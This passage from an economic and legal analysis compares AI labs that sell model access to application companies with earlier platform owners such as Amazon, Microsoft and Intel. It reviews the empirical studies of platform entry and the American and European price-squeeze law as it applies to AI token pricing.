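Snowflake, which makes software for analysing large amounts of company data, is the closest parallel to an application company that buys from a lab. Amazon began selling a similar service, Redshift, in 2013. Snowflake opened for business two years later on machines rented from Amazon, and later added the clouds of Microsoft and Google, which also sell competing services. In its 2020 filing for a stock-market listing, Snowflake warned investors that its suppliers were also some of its main competitors.

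Snowflake's filing shows that its revenue rose from $96.7 million to $264.7 million in the year to January 2020, while its cost of revenue fell from 54% to 44% of revenue. That cost includes support staff as well as rented machines. As with tokens, Amazon's cost advantage was the share of Snowflake's price spent on rented machines multiplied by Amazon's percentage saving on each machine. Amazon doesn't publish that saving, but its cloud business had an operating margin of about 26% in 2019, after paying for research and sales. Assuming a 50% margin on the machines alone, Amazon could have undercut Snowflake by at most 22% of the price. An application company that spends 80% of its price on tokens faces a gap of 56%.

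Snowflake charged customers by usage, so heavy users brought in more revenue as well as raising its cloud bills. Its software also worked across three clouds, while Redshift tied customers to Amazon's. As Snowflake grew, it could commit to larger purchases, including at least $1.2 billion of cloud services over five years, and by the year to January 2024 its cost of revenue had fallen to 32% of revenue. Investors' money also helped Snowflake, which lost $348.5 million in the year to January 2020, more than its revenue.

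Amazon had little reason to stop Snowflake from competing with Redshift, its own data warehouse, because Snowflake usually ran on servers rented from Amazon. Anthropic is in a similar position when a law firm chooses Harvey and Harvey sends the hard questions to Opus.

Elastic published its search software, Elasticsearch, under a licence that let anyone sell it, and in 2015 Amazon started selling a hosted version to its own cloud customers. Elastic changed the licence in 2021 to stop this, but Amazon continued developing the last version under the old licence as OpenSearch. Elastic's revenue still grew from about $608 million in the year to April 2021 to almost $1.5 billion four years later. In AI, makers of open-weight models are the most exposed to this tactic, since any large cloud provider can host their models. Kimi K3's licence restricts large sellers of model access to guard against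 it.

### Counting the survivors

Cases like these are a biased sample. People remember Netscape for losing to its platform's owner and Snowflake for winning. They hear less about Intuit, whose personal finance program Quicken ran on Windows and competed with Microsoft Money. Microsoft agreed to buy Intuit in 1994, dropped the deal when the government sued to block it, and stopped selling Money in 2009. Zhu and Liu list RealNetworks alongside Netscape as extinguished. RealNetworks did lose the market for media players, but it collected $761 million from Microsoft in a 2005 settlement and stayed in business.

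Spotify survived something close to a price squeeze. Apple took 30% of the price of subscriptions bought inside iPhone apps, or about $3 on a $9.99 music plan. Spotify paid roughly 70% of its revenue to music rights holders, so the fee left it with almost nothing from those subscriptions. Apple Music paid no outside fee. Spotify stopped selling subscriptions inside the app and signed people up on the web instead, and it remained larger than Apple Music. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

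A better way to judge the danger is to count how many of a large group of dependent firms the owner starts competing with. Zhu and Liu's June 2013 sample included 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. At that rate, it would sell about one in six of them within five years. The risk to successful sellers is higher, because Amazon favoured products that sold well and had good reviews. Products rated above 4 had 25% higher odds of Amazon entering than products with no ratings. Amazon may also have entered many of the best markets before the study began.

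Zhu and Liu compared each product Amazon had started selling itself with a similar one it hadn't. Prices were about the same, but Amazon shipped for free while outside sellers charged $1.84 on average. The products Amazon sold also had sales ranks 57% lower, meaning they sold much better. Amazon pays less to deliver each parcel because it ships so many, so this is the clearest measured example of a platform owner using a cost advantage that came from scale. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, though, because Amazon may also have subsidised shipping from its other profits and shown its own offers more prominently.

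Over the ten months, more than 40% of sellers stopped offering products that Amazon had not entered, and Amazon's entry raised that share by 6 percentage points. Entry had a larger effect on growth, with affected sellers reducing the number of products they offered by 24.1% relative to unaffected ones. Some of this might be because the products were already past their peak when Amazon chose them, which matching can't fully rule out. Zhu and Liu calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of Amazon's entry by 30% to more than 100%, depending on the outcome measured, to explain away the effects on products.

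Studies of other owners reach different results. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) used Google's launch of Google Photos in 2015 as a natural experiment on 6,620 apps. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps in categories Google hadn't entered, though more updates don't necessarily mean more profit. An earlier draft suggested that developers might be racing to stay ahead of Google, or that the launch might have drawn more users' attention to photography apps in general. The evidence favoured the second explanation, which would also explain why Spellbook booked more demonstrations after Anthropic released its legal tools.

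*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) studied Android developers who had reason to expect that Google would enter their market. They updated the threatened apps less, raised their prices and moved their effort to other apps. Raising prices makes sense for a developer who expects to lose most customers soon and wants to earn what it can from the loyal ones. Wen and Zhu also see a benefit, because fewer developers then build near-copies of the same app.

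*Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's new apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, but that Google's did not have the same benefits on Android. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, where outside sellers raised prices by 1.2% and sold 4.8% more after JD.com introduced competing products, which together would increase a seller's revenue by about 6%. JD.com chose cheap, popular items, so there was probably enough demand for everyone.

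So an owner's entry harms some dependent firms and helps others, even within the same kind of market. Most of these studies cover small sellers and phone apps, and none covers a company whose largest cost is what it buys from the owner. They are therefore better evidence of how often owners enter than of what a squeeze would do to a company like Cursor.

### Why an owner might leave its dependents alone

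Intel sold the processors in most personal computers and mostly left other firms to make the devices that plugged into those computers. Zhu and Liu summarise a field study by Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson (2007), which found that Intel competed with device makers only when their products contained new platform interfaces, the connections that other products would have to use. Even then, it organised itself internally to show device makers that it wanted them to make money. They had to invest heavily in designs that worked only with Intel's chips, which they wouldn't have done if they expected Intel to take their market. Without good devices, Intel would have sold fewer processors.

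Amazon's sellers had to set up little more than a seller account and a product page, so Amazon risked less by competing with them. Zhu and Liu found that Amazon tended to avoid selling products whose sellers had to answer many customer questions. Each additional answer a month lowered the odds of Amazon's entry by about 10%.

A platform owner with no rivals can profit from restraint toward the firms built on it, even if nobody needs encouragement to invest. Suppose customers would pay $100 for an application company's product and $90 for a lab's own version. Each product has $20 of costs besides tokens, and for simplicity the tokens cost the lab nothing. The table shows what the lab earns per customer.

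| Situation | By selling tokens to the application company | By selling its own product instead |
|---|---|---|
| No other supplier, and the lab can charge any price for tokens | $80 | $70 |
| No other supplier, and the token price is fixed at $30 | $30 | $70 |
| A rival lab sells equally good tokens for $30 | $30 | $20 |

If the lab can charge what it likes, it can take the whole $80 that the company's better product earns above its other costs, so the lab has no reason to drive that product out. If the lab has to sell tokens at $30, perhaps because it charges every customer the same list price, it earns more by cutting the company off and selling its own product.

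That stops working once a rival lab sells equally good tokens. The application company can then cover its costs at a price of $50, so customers get a product worth $50 more than they pay. To match that, the lab has to sell its own version for $40, which leaves $20 after its other costs. It does better by selling tokens for $30. The argument for restraint is therefore stronger when labs compete, as long as the application company's product is better. If customers valued the lab's version $10 more than the application company's, the lab would earn $40 from it and should enter the market.

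In 2003, the economist Joseph Farrell and the legal scholar Philip Weiser collected the known exceptions to this argument. One is a fixed price for access, as in the middle row. An owner may also attack a dependent firm that could replace the platform. Microsoft spent heavily on a browser it gave away because it feared that programmers would write software for Netscape's browser instead of for Windows, after which customers wouldn't care which operating system they had.

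Labs have a similar reason to worry about software that switches models without the user noticing. If lawyers think of themselves as Harvey users, Harvey can move their work to whichever lab is cheapest. A lab might then accept a loss on its own legal product to keep a direct relationship with law firms. The table excludes this motive because it covers only what the lab earns from one customer today.

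Farrell and Weiser also point out that platform owners make mistakes. An owner can misjudge how much the firms built on its platform are worth to it, or a division that sells a product may win an internal argument against the division that supplies that product's competitors.

### Price squeezes in the courts

The classic American price-squeeze case was against Alcoa, which made more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot in the United States and rolled some of it into sheet, in competition with firms that bought its ingot. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand held that Alcoa had charged too much for ingot and too little for sheet, so that other rollers could not make an adequate profit even if they rolled as cheaply as Alcoa did. After the war the government sold Reynolds and Kaiser aluminium plants it had built, which gave the rollers other large suppliers.

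The US Supreme Court abandoned Hand's approach in the 2009 linkLine case. AT&T sold internet connections over telephone lines to households and also sold access to those lines to competing internet providers, which complained that it had raised the wholesale price while cutting the retail price. According to WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, the Court examined the two prices separately, reasoning that two invalid claims don't combine into a valid one. A firm with no duty to sell to its competitors doesn't have to offer them terms they like. A low retail price is illegal only if it is below the firm's own costs and the firm has a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later.

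European courts reached the opposite conclusion. Deutsche Telekom owned the telephone lines into German homes, and for several years it charged competitors more to use a line than it charged its own customers. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a €12.6 million fine in 2010. Mondaq's *margin squeeze landmark judgment on the application of abuse rules* explains that the Court looked at the gap between the two prices, so neither had to be unlawful by itself.

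The Court of Justice's *TeliaSonera Sverige* (2011) concerned a former Swedish state monopoly whose copper lines reached almost every household. TeliaSonera had no legal obligation to sell the wholesale product, but the Court held that it could still break the law by squeezing the margins of the companies it chose to supply. If the wholesale price is higher than the retail price, the Court considers harm to competition probable. If a positive margin remains, it requires evidence that the prices make competing harder. TeliaSonera could defend itself by showing that its prices brought efficiencies that also benefited consumers. The Court did not accept new technology or high investment as an excuse, and it did not require proof that the company could recover its losses.

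The two systems differ partly because their judges fear different things. The American judges worried that firms would keep retail prices high to avoid lawsuits, and that courts would have to supervise two sets of prices. European law prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair prices, and the Court treats a squeeze as an abuse in its own right. It measures the squeeze by the dominant company's own costs, which that company can check in advance. Mandorff and Sahl (2013), in *The Role of the 'Equally Efficient Competitor'*, note that this principle began in the United States, although the European court has adopted it more explicitly.

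The two systems also treat regulation differently. Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion in linkLine, thought that where a regulator can already correct unfair prices, the drawbacks of an antitrust case are likely to outweigh its benefits. Deutsche Telekom was regulated too, but the Court of Justice ruled that the regulatory framework did not excuse the company, as lawyers writing in Competition Policy International point out. History probably matters as well. Europe's telephone companies had built their networks under legal monopolies, so judges had less reason to worry about taking away a reward for taking risks.

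The two rules could lead to opposite results for the same AI subscription. In the earlier example of a heavy user on a $200 plan, serving the tokens cost the lab $123, while a rival's token bill was $492. Under the American rule the plan would probably be lawful, because $200 is above the lab's cost, though a court might count other costs. A rival matching that price would have a negative margin, so under the European rule harm is probable if the same holds for the average subscriber and the lab is dominant.

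Dominance is the hardest part to prove. European courts normally presume it when a firm has half the market. Nicolas estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of corporate AI spending, so the larger of them has at least 43%. Whether its share reaches half could depend on whether the market includes chat subscriptions and open-weight models, or only the most capable models. The lab would also argue that application companies don't need its model. The Court said that a squeeze on an input that isn't indispensable may have no harmful effect. Lindy's move to an open-weight model would support the lab's argument, but Harvey's continued use of Opus for its hardest work would weaken it.

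A successful case could still come too late. The Court of Justice explained the law in February 2011, about eight years after TeliaSonera's pricing ended in January 2003. In that time, a lab that releases a model every eight weeks would release about 52.

### What competition authorities have said about AI

The labs themselves depend on large cloud companies. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on partnerships between the two, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff were concerned that the partnerships might make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power, and that a lab might find it expensive to switch cloud providers.

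Europe has been more willing to intervene while an inquiry is still open. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competitors' AI chatbots, free of charge, until the Commission finishes its investigation, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta doesn't sell tokens to those competitors, but it controls an app that their users already have on their phones, much as Facebook controlled the news feed that Zynga relied on. An interim order also avoids the delay of an eight-year court case.

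France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined AI agents in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Such opinions examine how a sector works and don't punish anyone. In December France hosted a summit of the G7 countries' competition authorities on the key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that regulators in Europe and the United States are investigating the risk that companies will monopolise important parts of the AI industry.

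Most of this attention goes to what labs have to buy and to the channels that bring chatbots to people. Much less goes to the price an application company pays for tokens compared with the price of the lab's own subscription. The Commission could bring a case about those prices under its 2026 guidelines, which include the squeeze test. Its leadership also seems to have some faith in competition between AI companies, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

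### What AI labs share with earlier owners

Labs can do most of what hurt dependent firms on earlier platforms. They can restrict access to their models, as Anthropic did when it withdrew most of Windsurf's capacity. They can bundle products, as OpenAI already does by tying token discounts to the use of Codex. They can also copy a product once its maker has proved that people want it, and Claude now works inside Word, as Spellbook does. Labs can use these methods whether or not their tokens are cheap.

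Labs cannot give everything away as Microsoft gave away its browser, because each extra user costs them money, and people who run agents all day cost them a lot. A simple chat question costs less than a cent to answer, so a lab could afford to offer free versions of products that rely on short answers. Netscape's history is therefore more relevant to companies that sell such products than to companies that sell agents.

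AI also has no single owner. Novell could not move WordPerfect's Windows customers to an equally good operating system that ran the same programs, but an AI application company can choose among several labs and a growing number of open-weight models. Replit changed supplier in only days, while a computer user who left Windows had to replace programs and learn new ones. A lab would come closest to Microsoft's position if its model were so much better that customers refused any other. In October 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were much too close in quality for either lab to be in that position.

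Application companies also reach their customers without going through a lab. Amazon decided which seller appeared first on a product page, and Facebook decided who saw FarmVille's posts, but Anthropic does not control Harvey's access to law firms. This could change if people start most of their work in a lab's assistant and let it choose which outside software to use. The lab would then control access to customers, which application companies couldn't buy from a competing supplier or make up for with cheaper tokens.
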